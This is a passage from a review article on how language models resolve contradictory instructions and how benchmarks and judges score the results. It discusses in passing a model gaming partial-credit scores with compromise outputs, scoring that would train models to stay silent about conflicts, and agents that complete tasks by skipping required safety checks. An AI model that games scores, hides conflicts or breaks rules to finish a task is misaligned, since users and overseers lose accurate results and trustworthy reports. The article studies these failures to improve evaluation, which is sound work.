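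|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.4% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.9% | 98.8% | 95.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73.8% | 96.0% | 68.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 70.1% | 88.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 33.1% | 70.6% | 82.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 78.3% | 93.2% | 85.0% |

Firmer wording helped the weaker models most, partly because the strongest had little room to improve. The fall in the last column is harder to interpret, because those replies had to meet two requirements instead of one. If the models still obeyed the original rule 93.2% of the time and gave the right refusal in 91% of those replies, the average would be 85.0% with no extra violations of the rule. To explain DeepSeek V3.1's result the same way, its refusal would have to be right only 46% of the time. McCauley and colleagues give the same caution about the average. A polite refusal in the model's own words might also have served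 the company equally well.

Qwen's rise doesn't have this problem, because every reply that passed the strictest test also followed the original rule. The model therefore followed that rule at least 82.0% of the time, up from 70.6%. A scripted refusal may help a weak model by giving it something definite to write.

When the system message restricted the topic, a judge found that 5.4% of replies partly fulfilled the user's request and 3.7% fulfilled it completely. Both kinds of reply broke the company's rule, and about three in five of them did so without giving the user a full answer.

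Another result suggests that models weigh an instruction's specificity against its authority. When the system message banned one named tool, models complied 89.5% of the time on average, but when it banned all tools, they complied only 53.2% of the time. This pattern would arise if models treated a user's request for a particular tool as an exception to the total ban, because the request comes later and is more specific. A simpler explanation is that a model without any tools often has no other way to help.

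These scores cover only the first half of the ranking procedure. A model should also follow the parts of the user's request that don't conflict with the system's rule, but in many of these scenarios it can pass by refusing the whole request. The models weren't refusing everything, since they succeeded on an average of 96.6% of requests that didn't conflict with the rule.

### Can one ranking settle every conflict?

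Tang and colleagues, who described the city council with the divided budget, doubt that a single stable ranking can work. They draw a model's priorities as a graph in which each point is an instruction or a value. An arrow runs from one point to another if the model favours the first when it has to choose between them. They give two reasons why such a graph may not reduce to a fixed ranking.

The arrows depend on context, including the user, the earlier conversation and the time. A novelist may want creativity to come before factual accuracy, while a researcher may want the reverse. The arrows can also form a loop, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. The step-by-step procedure then has nowhere to start, because no requirement ranks above all the others.

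The best reply to the first point is to write the context into the requirements. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues rank three traffic rules. The most important is not to overtake a car in a danger zone, the next is to overtake a car that seems obstructed, and the least important is not to overtake at all. A driver who knows nothing about the car ahead should stay behind it. If the car seems obstructed, the driver should overtake, but if it is also in a danger zone, the driver should stay behind. The same ranking produces all three verdicts. Similarly, a requirement such as "in fiction, put creativity before accuracy" can have a fixed place in a list.

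This works only for contexts that someone anticipated. Each new kind of user or task may need another condition, and the list could become too long for anyone to write or check. If it does, Tang and colleagues' point is still a practical objection, even though a fixed ranking can in principle give different answers in different situations.

Loops are a real risk when a model combines several ordering rules. Suppose a user gives three instructions on successive days:

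1. On Monday, emails to developers must have exactly five sentences.
2. On Tuesday, messages about the demo, by email or chat, must have exactly ten.
3. On Wednesday, all emails must have exactly fifteen.

An email to a developer about the demo falls under all three instructions. A model might follow the more specific instruction, or the later one if neither is more specific, but this rule can't settle the email's length because it ranks another length above each option. It ranks five sentences above fifteen because emails to developers are one kind of email, fifteen above ten because Wednesday's instruction is later than Tuesday's, and ten above five because Tuesday's is later than Monday's.

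Following only the later instruction breaks the loop and gives fifteen sentences, which is a practical argument for Olson and colleagues' position. Numbered levels of authority can't form a loop either, but they can leave ties. A developer can therefore prevent loops by design. Tang and colleagues' graph describes what a model actually favours, and they report no experiment measuring how often real models' preferences form loops.

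Their argument is strongest for moral dilemmas, where people disagree about the right answer and no ranking would satisfy everyone. They ask whether a model should then refuse, present several perspectives, or let users set its priorities beforehand. The conflict over the email's length is much easier to resolve, because the user can say which number matters.

### Settling conflicts before the model writes

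Some conflicts come from instructions written long before the request. Agents often load *skills*, which are reusable packages of instructions and scripts for a type of task, and skills by different authors can contradict each other. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system that merges several skills into one and resolves their contradictions before the agent starts the task.

Language models first split each skill into separate requirements and record when each one applies. Other models then compare pairs that are likely to interact and sort them into hard conflicts, soft conflicts, duplicates and compatible pairs. What happens next depends on the type:

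- For a hard conflict, the system looks for a difference in when the requirements apply. One spreadsheet skill may recommend a particular software library for editing, while another allows only standard tools for auditing, so the merged skill assigns each to its own stage. If there is no such difference, the system writes down which requirement has priority.
- For a soft conflict, such as concise code against extensive comments, it looks for a common wording and checks that this violates neither original. If the check fails, it treats the pair as a hard conflict.
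- For duplicates, it keeps the more specific version.

The check on common wordings guards against compromise outputs. It should reject "write about seven sentences" as a way to merge the two length requirements, and the system would then decide which one takes priority.

The team increased the total number of requirements from 20 to 140 on 164 programming tasks with four skills. The success rate fell from 70.6% to 27.9% with the skills simply loaded together, but only from 82.5% to 70.8% with the merged skill.

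Resolving contradictions accounts for only part of that benefit. In a separate test, hard conflicts lowered the success rate by 10.7 percentage points, duplicates by 6.5 and soft conflicts by 4.7. The gains were smaller with skills that people had published. Compared with a method in which a model rewrites, criticises and revises the combined instructions, SkillFusion raised success by 4.8 points on spreadsheet tasks, 4.0 on web browsing and 3.8 on software repair.

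SkillFusion also misses some conflicts. In a set of 300 pairs that people had checked, it found 50 of the 60 incompatible pairs and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 240. A version that compared every pair found 55 but wrongly flagged 24. It also preserved only 71.7% of the original requirements, compared with 90.0% for the selective version, probably because it tried to resolve conflicts that didn't exist.

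Because the system merges the skills before any user makes a request, it can't take that user's preference into account. If one skill required exactly five sentences and another at least ten for the same emails, the merged skill would have to favour one length for every user. The system links its decisions to the original instructions, so a user who wants the other length can still find where the choice was made and change it.

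## How to score an output when not every requirement can be met

A ranking can determine which requirement a model should drop, but an evaluator still has to score the result. Most scores come from benchmarks whose requirements are compatible, and these scores can mislead when two requirements contradict each other.

### Scores built for compatible requirements

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. It reports the share of requirements met and the all-pass rate, which is the share of outputs that meet every requirement. Both have a strict version, which checks the output as written, and a loose version, which passes a requirement if the output meets it after the program removes any combination of the bold and italic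 markers, the first line and the last line. Ignoring an opening line such as "Sure, here it is:" is reasonable because it isn't part of an email. GPT-4's all-pass rate was 76.9% under the strict version and 79.3% under the loose one.

Zhou and colleagues warn that the loose version can pass outputs that should fail, for instance when removing a line brings a text within its word limit. It can even credit a reply with meeting two contradictory requirements, because each requirement may pass under a different combination of removals. Suppose an email has three paragraphs, each on its own line, with three, five and two sentences. It meets "at least ten sentences" as written and "exactly five sentences" once the program removes the first and last lines.

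*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a plain request and adds one requirement at a time, up to five. Its soft satisfaction rate is the per-requirement rate, and its hard satisfaction rate is the all-pass rate. It also measures how many requirements a model meets in a row as the list grows. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 averaged about three.

InFoBench, a 2024 benchmark, breaks each instruction into yes-or-no questions, according to *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025). An evaluator can then score a reply by the share of questions answered yes. ComplexBench, also from 2024, combines requirements through structures such as chains and selections, according to Xu and colleagues, who built COMPLEXIF.

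Requirements can depend on each other, which affects how an output should be scored. In a selection, a condition decides which requirement applies. If an email must include a summary when it runs past eight sentences and must omit one otherwise, a six-sentence email only has to omit the summary, and a checklist that counted both requirements would mark it down unfairly. In a chain, one step builds on another. If a model must list a product's features and then rank them, leaving out the list makes it fail both requirements.

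Newer benchmarks mostly use the same two rates. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) takes both from FollowBench. COMPLEXIF reports them for tasks and constraints, and Vasileva adds a graded score.

Two models can rank differently depending on whether we count the outputs that meet every requirement or the individual requirements met. On Vasileva's feasible prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro meets every requirement 39.4% of the time, compared with 24.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. But Flash-Lite meets 56.6% of the individual requirements, compared with 42.1% for Pro. Pro's outputs tend to pass or fail as a whole, partly because it often fails to mark off its final answer.

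Using either rate assumes that some output can meet every requirement, and the benchmark designers try to ensure this. Zhou and colleagues removed illogical prompts, and Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of 50-turn conversations, keeps a requirement only if each judge considers it satisfiable in at least 70 of 100 task contexts. This filter still admits requirements that are impossible in some contexts, and it doesn't by itself catch contradictory pairs.

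### One request, five replies

Suppose the email has eight requirements: exactly five sentences, at least ten sentences, a given opening phrase, a given closing phrase, "demo" in lowercase, a formal tone, no technical jargon, and a Chinese idiom. Only the first two conflict, so an email can meet at most seven. Every email below meets the other six requirements.

The last column gives partial credit for the two sentence-count requirements. An email of $n$ sentences, with $n$ between five and ten, scores $1-|n-5|/5$ for "exactly five" and $\min(1,\,n/10)$ for "at least ten".

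| Reply | Requirements met | All-pass score | Share of attainable maximum | Partial credit for the two counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five sentences, no comment | 7/8 | 0 | 7/7 | 1.5 |
| Five sentences, choice explained | 7/8 | 0 | 7/7 | 1.5 |
| Seven sentences, no comment | 6/8 | 0 | 6/7 | 1.3 |
| Ten sentences, no comment | 7/8 | 0 | 7/7 | 1.0 |
| A clarifying question, no email | 0/8 | 0 | 0/7 | 0 |

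The all-pass score is the same for every reply, but the count of requirements met ranks the seven-sentence email below the emails of five and ten sentences. Dividing this count by the attainable maximum keeps that order, and a score of 1 then always means that no email could have met more requirements.

Dividing each score by the attainable maximum also makes averages fairer. If half of a benchmark's prompts are like this one and the other half are consistent, a model that always does as well as possible meets an average of 93.75% of the requirements, but its adjusted score is 100%. An evaluator can also restore a yes-or-no score by reporting the share of outputs that reach the maximum, which includes the five-sentence and ten-sentence emails but not the compromise.

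Neither change moves the question out of last place, although He and colleagues consider asking the most desirable response to a contradictory instruction. The five-sentence email that doesn't explain its choice also still ties with the one that does.

The explanation may even lower the score. If the verifier checks the whole reply, a one-sentence note about the conflict at the start gives the reply six sentences and the wrong opening phrase. The reply then meets five requirements, one fewer than the silent compromise. IFEval's loose version would correct for this by removing the first line, but a reply with a two-line note would still fail. It is safer to have the model mark off the email, as Vasileva does with her answers, and to check the note separately.

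### Finding the attainable maximum

For a small problem, an evaluator can find the best achievable score by trying every possibility. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) does this with three laboratories, each of which has either flipped its records or left them unchanged. A and B should match, B and C should match, and A and C should differ. Of the eight possible assignments, six satisfy two of these relations and two satisfy none, so the maximum is two. Since six assignments tie at this maximum, the score alone doesn't determine which one to prefer.

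The evaluator can easily list the possible sentence counts, without trying every possible email, and see that none meets both length requirements. The evaluator then has to show that the other six requirements can be met in five or ten sentences, and one example email of either length is enough to prove this.

Proving that two requirements contradict each other needs similar care. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of conflicting instructions given to agents, has a scenario in which one instruction requires a JSON object and another requires a YAML mapping, two formats for structured data. Valid JSON can also be read as YAML, so one output can meet both requirements. The team tested for JSON first, which is enough to label the agent's choice, but someone calculating the attainable maximum should count both requirements as met.

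### What partial credit can show

In the last column of the table, the seven-sentence email scores higher than the ten-sentence one, even though it meets neither requirement and the ten-sentence email meets one. The total for an email of $n$ sentences is $2-n/10$ when $n$ is between five and ten, so every compromise scores higher than the ten-sentence email. A model that usually writes ten-sentence emails could therefore raise its score by cutting them to seven sentences, which breaks both requirements.

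Five sentences still scores highest, but only because of how the formulas scale the errors. Each sentence above five lowers the score for "exactly five" by 0.2 and raises the score for the other requirement by 0.1. The evaluator has in effect given "exactly five" twice the weight, probably without meaning to. In the earlier penalty calculation, which counted each sentence equally, every length from five to ten tied.

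ScopeIF's rule, which adds only the average credit for missed requirements to the number met, avoids the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gives about 0.94 to five sentences, 0.88 to ten and 0.83 to seven. An evaluator could also record near misses without turning them into points. *MCJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges, labels each requirement "yes", "partial" or "no", and an evaluator could report the number of each.

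There is still a good case for partial credit, partly because outputs rarely meet every requirement on a long list. If two models had true all-pass rates of 1% and 2%, they would succeed about three and six times on 300 prompts, which is too small a difference to show that one is better. Scoring each requirement separately uses much more of the information in each output.

Partial credit can also help explain what went wrong. Vasileva subtracts the pass rate from the average graded score and calls the difference the comprehension-maintenance gap. Across all feasible prompts, the gap is 7.4 points for GPT-5.5 (87.2 minus 79.8) and 27.0 for Llama 3.1 70B (71.6 minus 44.6). She interprets a large gap as a sign that a model understands a requirement but fails to carry it through. The gap for each type of requirement also helps predict where compliance falls most as lists of requirements grow.

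Partial credit may not show that the model understood the instruction. A nine-sentence email scores 0.9 on "at least ten sentences" even if the instruction had no effect on its length. An evaluator could check by scoring emails that the model wrote without any length requirement. Only credit above that baseline suggests that the instruction made a difference.

Finally, a near miss can still be useful. Someone who plans to edit the email can delete two sentences from a seven-sentence draft faster than they can write a new one. If the evaluator knows that a person will edit the draft, the credit should depend on how much editing remains. A near miss has no such benefit for a company that sends emails automatically or a user who doesn't notice that the length is wrong.

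### Weights, priorities and essential requirements

If the user cares more about one requirement, it can carry more weight. Suppose "exactly five" counts for three points and the other seven requirements count for one each, for a total of ten. The five-sentence email then earns nine points, the ten-sentence email seven and the compromise six. No email can earn more than nine, so nine becomes the new attainable maximum.

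But with weights, enough small successes can make up for one important failure. A five-sentence email that misses four of the six undisputed requirements scores five points, fewer than the compromise. That ranking may be right for a casual email, but not if only five sentences fit on the page.

*CFBench* (2024) deals with this by separating primary requirements from secondary ones. If a reply meets every primary requirement, its score is

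$$0.5+0.5A,$$

where $A$ is the average score for the secondary ones. The reply succeeds if this is above 0.8, a threshold based on feedback from users, so it has to meet more than 60% of the secondary requirements. OpenAI's o1-preview met 87.0% of individual requirements and all requirements on 63.4% of prompts. Its success rate under the priority rule was in between, at 71.8%.

If "exactly five" is the only primary requirement, the five-sentence email succeeds, since it also meets six of the seven other requirements and scores about 0.93. The seven- and ten-sentence emails miss the primary requirement. If both sentence counts are primary, every email misses at least one, and the rule is no more useful than the all-pass score.

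A stricter approach is to give a reply zero if it breaks an essential requirement. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred language models, applies this rule to requirements that users rarely state. A reply that is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive scores zero, no matter how many explicit requirements it meets.

*Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar principle to tasks where breaking a rule could cause real harm. Its benchmark, LogiSafetyBench, has 240 tasks in finance, remote healthcare and smart homes. A model receives software tools, the text of a regulation and a user's request, and has to write a program that calls the tools. The request omits the safety steps. For example, a user might ask the model to create an account and grant it access,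 without mentioning that the model has to verify the account first.

A program passes only if it both achieves the user's goal and keeps every applicable rule. Song and colleagues divide programs that don't pass into three groups. A benign failure keeps the rules but doesn't complete the task, an unsafe failure breaks a rule and doesn't complete the task, and an "unsafe success" completes the task by breaking a rule. They consider unsafe successes the most serious. An unsafe success could get nearly full marks if outputs are scored by the share of requirements met, and a user who sees the finished task has little reason to look for a missing check.

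In the smart-home tasks, GPT-5 passed 75% when the request set out the steps and 28% when the request described only the goal. Broken rules may not explain the whole drop, because programs can also fail by using the tools incorrectly. The three groups can separate these causes, but a pass rate alone can't. The checks cover only the order of the tool calls, so they can confirm that a program verified an account before granting access, but not that a payment was within a safe limit.

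Giving an unsafe success no credit is fair because every task has a safe solution. The team built each task from a sequence of tool calls that achieves the goal and follows the rules. No output can satisfy contradictory requirements, so an evaluator can't treat both as essential. At most one of the two sentence counts can be a requirement that voids the score when missed.

The attainable maximum should then be the highest score among outputs that meet every essential requirement. If the company's limit of eight sentences is essential, it becomes a ninth requirement and rules out the ten-sentence email. The best remaining email has five sentences and meets eight of the nine requirements.

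### Scoring against several readings

When a request is ambiguous, the evaluator may not know which reading the user meant. A benchmark with one reference answer then marks answers that are correct under another reading as wrong, as happened with the question about the richest club.

A better method is to list the acceptable readings and compare the answer with each. Let $s(o,r)$ be the score of output $o$ under reading $r$, and $P(r)$ the share of users who mean $r$. The evaluator can take the best score under any reading, the worst, or the average:

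$$S(o)=\sum_r P(r)\,s(o,r).$$

The table applies these to the fund that returned 14.72% under its Direct plan and 13.97% under its Regular plan. It assumes that 60% of users mean the Direct plan and that figures must match exactly.

| Answer | Best reading | Average over users | Worst reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.72%, plan not mentioned | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both figures, labelled | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 14.35%, the average of the two | 0 | 0 | 0 |

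Scoring an output by its best reading doesn't distinguish a silent guess from a complete answer. Averaging the scores across readings does, but it requires an estimate of what users mean. Scoring by the worst reading requires no estimate, but it gives a good guess the same score as an answer that averages the two returns.

Exact matching isn't always practical, but a tolerance can let blended answers pass. Yadav and colleagues calculate five defensible returns for this fund (13.66%, 13.97%, 14.72%, 15.12% and 15.67%), depending on the plan, the period, how payouts are treated and whether the investor pays in monthly. With a tolerance of 5% around each, the ranges overlap and cover everything from about 12.98% to 16.45%. An evaluator who accepted a match with any reading would pass any figure in that range.

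Two changes would prevent this. When checking an answer's basis, the evaluator can compare the figure with only the reading that the answer states. The tolerance should also be less than half the smallest difference between readings, here about 0.15 percentage points, so that no figure can match two of them.

Yadav et al. score a missing detail only if it is *material*, meaning that changing it moves the answer beyond the tolerance. They prefer the model to use what is known about the investor, and otherwise to state its assumption and name the alternatives. It should ask only if it has no basis for an answer. He et al. put asking first. The difference makes sense for their tasks, since a reader can compare two labelled percentages at a glance but may not want two versions of a long email.

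When a request for advice or an explanation is ambiguous, the evaluator can rarely calculate a correct answer for each reading, but can describe the user instead. Yadav and colleagues cite *Contextualized Evaluations* for the finding that verdicts on underspecified requests change once the evaluator has context about the user. A judge without this context has to guess who the reader is, and might prefer an explanation with many definitions until told that the reader is a specialist. Scoring each reply separately for a beginner and a specialist would show whether it suits both.

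### Scoring what happens after a question

A clarifying question scores zero in the main table because the evaluator stops before the user can answer. *SCICONVBENCH* (Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the conversation continue. Its 1,142 cases are requests for scientific calculations with either missing or contradictory information. The tested model can ask one question per turn, and a second language model plays the user, answering from a complete specification that the tested model can't see. At the end, the tested model writes its own specification of the task.

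They report three rates:

- the *final resolution rate* is the share of cases in which the specification is correct and preserves what the user wanted;
- the *conversation-grounded resolution rate* is the share in which the model also clarified every planted problem with the user;
- the *silent resolution rate* is the difference, made up of correct specifications that the model reached without doing so.

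Across five models, the silent rate averaged 8.2 percentage points for missing information and 14.7 for contradictions, even though the models were prompted to look for both and clarify them. On 73 contradictory requests about differential equations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a correct specification 31.5% of the time but never clarified all the problems with the user. These weren't necessarily lucky guesses, because a model can use scientific knowledge to work out which of two conflicting statements is wrong, but it has no similar way to work out whether the user wants five sentences or ten.

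Missing information and contradictions also need separate scores, because an average would hide which model handles each better. By the grounded rate, GPT-5.2 did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with missing information (52.7% against 41.7%) but much worse with contradictions (56.0% against 82.7%).

The score varied little with the choice of simulated user in a check on 80 cases with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. Three different simulated users gave grounded rates from 42.5% to 46.2%. Scores could still differ with real users, who may not know the answer, because all three simulated users were language models that followed a hidden specification.

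Scoring should also penalize unnecessary questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) reports how often a model asks one after it has resolved everything it needed to. That measure leaves out pointless questions asked earlier. Somasekharan and colleagues count those too by measuring precision, the share of questions that address a planted problem.

Using a conversation score for the email changes the order considerably. The table is based on the assumptions that the model writes the right length once it knows which length the user wants, and that users correct only the choices the reply mentions.

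| First reply | If the user wanted five | If the user wanted ten |
|---|---|---|
| Five sentences, no comment | Right | Wrong |
| Five sentences, choice explained | Right | Right after a correction |
| Seven sentences, no comment | Wrong | Wrong |
| Ten sentences, no comment | Wrong | Right |
| A clarifying question | Right after an answer | Right after an answer |

The clarifying question moves from last place to near the top, and the explanation now gets some credit. Only the compromise fails both users. Whether the explanation or the question ranks first depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to a correction and to an answer.

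### A protocol for contradictory requests

Existing benchmarks already contain most of what an evaluator needs, but spread across different studies. The right-hand column lists proposals for filling the gaps.

| What to measure | Existing practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Attainable maximum | Vasileva proves that her impossible prompts have no complete solution | Calculate the maximum for each prompt and report how often outputs reach it |
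| Neither rate | Geng and colleagues measure it for six pairs of requirements | Correct it for requirements that the model fails anyway |
| Disclosure | He and colleagues, and *Silent Arbitration*, label it | Check notes to the user apart from the email |
| Choice of action | *Silent Arbitration* separates taking one side, compromising and answering each side | Report each action with the requirements it met |
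| False alarms | He and colleagues, McCauley and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues include requests without conflicts | Change one number, so that both versions have equally many requirements |
| Result after clarification | Somasekharan and colleagues simulate the user | Let the user correct a stated assumption as well as answer questions |

The evaluator first writes three versions of each request, one contradictory and two consistent. The contradictory version asks for exactly five sentences and at least ten. One consistent version asks for exactly five and at least *four*, and the other for exactly *twelve* and at least ten. All three have eight requirements. McCauley and colleagues also use controls without a conflict, but changing only one number makes it easier to attribute a change in behaviour to the contradiction.

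If a model reports a conflict in either twin, that is a false alarm. The twins also show how often the model fails to write exactly five sentences, or at least ten, when the requirements don't conflict. These failure rates are used to correct the neither rate, and they already account for the difficulty of handling a second length requirement.

For each contradictory request, the evaluator then records how many requirements the email meets, whether it meets either sentence count, whether the reply mentions the conflict, and which action the model took, such as compromising or refusing. These are recorded separately because the same action can have different results. In *Silent Arbitration*, 45% of replies to opposing personas took one side, 30% compromised, 23% answered for each persona separately and 2% refused. Of the 4,348 compromises, 35% were closer to one persona than the other. For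 the email, the evaluator can see which requested length a compromise is closer to by counting sentences, without needing a judge.

If a reply contains two labelled emails, the evaluator should check each one separately. A promise to write an email shouldn't count as an email. Similarly, *Position, Role or Label?* takes an agent's first relevant tool call as its choice and doesn't count an option that the agent only describes. The first action also matters when scoring requests for clarification, because a question asked after the agent has cancelled a flight comes too late.

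Next, the evaluator has the simulated user prefer five sentences in half of the conversations and ten in the other half, because otherwise a model that always picks the later requirement could appear to understand the user. The user answers questions and objects when the model states a wrong choice, but doesn't correct a wrong choice that the model makes without stating it. In Somasekharan and colleagues' version, the conversation ends when the model delivers its specification, so the user can't respond to an assumption stated there.

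Finally, the evaluator should repeat the test with several wordings. *Silent Arbitration* compared three ways of assigning the same two personas. The average difference between their response distributions was 0.283, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), compared with 0.032 for simple paraphrases. Assigning two separate roles led to more separate answers, while merging their traits into one description led to more one-sided ones. A compromise rate measured with a single wording may therefore reflect the prompt as much as the model.

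## Whether checkers and judges score such outputs correctly

To apply the scoring rules above correctly, an evaluator must know which requirements conflict and whether an output meets each of them. A mistake about either can make a model seem to compromise when it didn't, or hide a compromise it made.

### Filtering out impossible prompts

Vasileva builds prompts from randomly drawn requirements, so she needs a compatibility checker, a program that rejects contradictory combinations before any model receives them. It always rejects certain pairs, such as including numbers as digits and using no digits. For other combinations, it checks the specific numbers and words in the requirements. For example, it rejects a request for exactly fifty words in six sentences of at least ten words each, because those sentences would total at least sixty words.

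| Requirements | Pairs among them | Share rejected | Expected if 6.2% of pairs conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 32% | 32% |
| 6 | 15 | 61% | 62% |
| 8 | 28 | 82% | 83% |
| 10 | 45 | 94% | 94% |
| 12 | 66 | 98% | 99% |

The last column assumes that any two requirements have a 6.2% chance of conflicting, whatever else the prompt contains. The chance that $k$ requirements contain no conflict is then

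$$0.938^{\,k(k-1)/2},$$

which fits all five rates closely. Two requirements rarely conflict, but twelve requirements make 66 pairs, and one conflict is enough to spoil the prompt.

Most prompts made by combining these requirements at random are therefore impossible to satisfy. Without the checker, even a perfect model would meet every requirement in about 18% of prompts with eight requirements and 2% of prompts with twelve. An evaluator could easily mistake that decline for a model's difficulty with long lists.

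The rates apply to Vasileva's pool of 36 requirement types, many of which control the layout of the whole text. People also rarely combine requirements at random. The checker rejects some compatible requirements because a verifier could score the output incorrectly. For instance, it doesn't allow a numbered list with a fixed set of integers, because the verifier would count the numbers that label the list items.

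A checker of this kind also catches only the conflicts that its designer anticipated. For example, sentence lengths can't both form a palindrome and increase from each sentence to the next, because a palindrome makes the first and last sentences equally long. Vasileva's published list of checks doesn't cover this conflict, but the list may be out of date, since it includes a requirement to reply entirely in JSON that isn't among the 36. If the checker does miss this conflict, it would do so in about 4% of random draws of eight requirements and 10% of draws of twelve.

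### What a logic solver can establish

A logic solver is a program that takes formal conditions and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. Given $n=5$ and $n\ge10$ for the number of sentences, it would report a contradiction even if nobody had listed that pair as conflicting.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, use a solver called Z3 to validate tests for agents that have to follow a company manual. Their system works in four steps:

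1. GPT-5.4 reads part of the manual and writes a task with a list of checks on the agent's actions. If a monitor is in stock, for example, the agent must check the inventory before sending someone to fetch it, and must not create a purchase order.
2. The same model separately writes a formal description of what the manual allows.
3. Z3 looks for a sequence of up to 16 actions that passes the checks but breaks the formal description, which suggests that a check is missing. It also looks for an allowed sequence that fails exactly one check, which suggests that this check is too strict.
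4. A language model proposes repairs, and the search starts again, for up to five rounds.

The final benchmark contains 285 of the 703 cases the system generated. Anand and colleagues inspected every case that passed automatically, removed a few, and found none in which the model had made the same mistake in both the checks and the formal description.

That inspection matters because the solver, Z3, can show that the two formal versions agree for sequences of up to 16 actions, but not that either matches the manual. One model wrote both versions from the same text, so a single misreading could put the same error in both. Anand and colleagues therefore don't claim to certify the checks against the manual.

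Two versions can also agree about a task that nobody can complete. For example, the original email request contains two contradictions, one about length and one about the opening line. Suppose each requirement became a check. A search for an email that passes every check but breaks the formal description would find nothing, because no email passes every check. A search for an email that fails exactly one check would also find nothing, because leaving out one check still leaves the other contradiction. Both searches would miss the problem, but a further query to determine whether any output passes all the checks would reveal it.

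When a requirement is written in ordinary language, a solver's proof applies only to the formal translation of it. If the translator turns "brief" into a limit of 100 words, the solver can prove only that the 100-word limit conflicts with another requirement, not that "brief" does. Solvers are therefore most useful for counts, required words and the order of actions, with a person checking the translation.

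### Notes that break the rule they describe

Verifiers can apply their fixed rules to the wrong text. Vasileva audited an earlier version of her benchmark, which had 30 types of requirement, and found 5,733 discrepancies among 55,962 recorded failures, or about one in ten. (She also gives the total as 59,897, which would barely change that share.) The table lists the five largest causes.

| Cause | Cases | Example |
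|---|---|---|
| Added notes | 3,721 | A note about avoiding the letter "j" contains a "j" |
| Formatting marks | 892 | The verifier takes an asterisk for the first letter of a sentence |
| Blocks of code | 503 | Full stops inside the code count as the ends of sentences |
| Numbered lists | 379 | "1." counts as a sentence |
| Puzzles with several solutions | 234 | A correct solution differs from the stored one |

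The verifier miscounts sentences in numbered lists, which could reverse its results for the contradictory email. If a model wrote five sentences as a numbered list, the verifier would count ten, so the email would fail "exactly five" and pass "at least ten".

Added notes account for 64.9% of the discrepancies. In a typical case, a model writes a whole essay without the letter "j" and then adds a note saying that it avoided the letter "j". For GPT-5.4 Pro, notes alone caused 78% of the failures on forbidden letters. Such notes also broke limits on word length and bans on repeated words and digits.

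Counting notes as part of the email penalises models for explaining what they did. If a model always wrote exactly five sentences and added a one-sentence explanation 40% of the time, its measured rate of meeting neither requirement would be 40%, while a model that wrote the same emails without comment would score 0%. Only the five-sentence emails are penalised, since a ten-sentence email with a note still has at least ten sentences. A note can also hide a failure by bringing a nine-sentence email up to ten. Training a model on these scores would teach it not to mention conflicts.

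In the current version, models must put their answer between two tags, and the verifiers score only the text inside. Vasileva estimates that the tags deal with the notes and the formatting marks, which together make up 80.5% of the discrepancies. Her newer results support this for notes, since only 210 of 5,267 failures on forbidden letters came from a model restating the rule.

Another 989 of those failures were refusals, in which the model said the task was infeasible and used the forbidden letter in its explanation. Such a refusal should fail if the task is possible, but it may be the best reply if the task is impossible. The verifier checks only for the letter, so it fails the refusal in both cases.

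Scoring only the tagged text also means that the score neither rewards an honest explanation nor penalizes a false one, such as a note promising five sentences above an email of seven. (Geng and colleagues' practice of deleting statements about the conflict before checking a reply has the same side effect.) Tags also work only if whoever uses the reply extracts the answer. If a company automatically sends the full reply to customers, the note is part of the email, and the verifier should count it.

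### Judges that accept a near equivalent

Judges can misapply a rule even when they read the right text. In *COMPLIBENCH*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested how well judges detect broken rules in 318 customer-service conversations about airlines, healthcare and insurance. They changed some of the rules that the simulated agent followed, so they knew where the violations were. The judge received the original rules and had to say which rule applied to each of the agent's turns and whether the agent broke it. The ranges below cover the three industries.

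| Judge | Compliant turns judged correctly | Violations found | Conversations with no judging errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88–92% | 91–95% | 49–57% |
| GPT-5 | 92–93% | 78–84% | 28–47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78–87% | 82–90% | 21–39% |
| GPT-4o | 83–90% | 51–57% | 11–18% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that judges are too strict with compliant turns and too lenient with violations. The evidence for strictness is weaker than it looks, because a judge had to both find no violation and name the right rule to be scored as correct on a compliant turn. When the team reviewed 208 of GPT-5's errors on these turns, 119 involved the wrong rule. In one, the judge correctly found no violation but matched a polite farewell to the rule about transferring calls. In only 25 of the 208 was the judge clearly too strict, such as by demanding exact wording when the rule allowed a paraphrase.

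The missed violations are more worrying for anyone scoring compromise outputs. In 41 of the 256 the team reviewed, GPT-5 accepted behaviour that resembled what the rule required but wasn't equivalent. For instance, it passed an agent that kept talking to the customer instead of transferring them to a person. A judge that makes this mistake might also accept a partly formal email when the instructions required a formal one.

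These detection rates shouldn't be taken as typical, because the team kept a planted violation only if another judge had missed it, which makes the test harder than everyday use. Some of the planted violations may also be mislabelled, since the other judge may have found no violation because there was none. Still, compromise outputs are also hard to judge, so an evaluator would learn less from a test of obvious violations.

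After training on 1,400 examples from the airline conversations, Qwen3 8B, a small model, found 87–89% of violations, up from 26–32%, including in the two industries it hadn't trained on. But the same pipeline produced the training examples and the test, so the model may have learned to recognise how that pipeline plants violations.

### When three judges disagree

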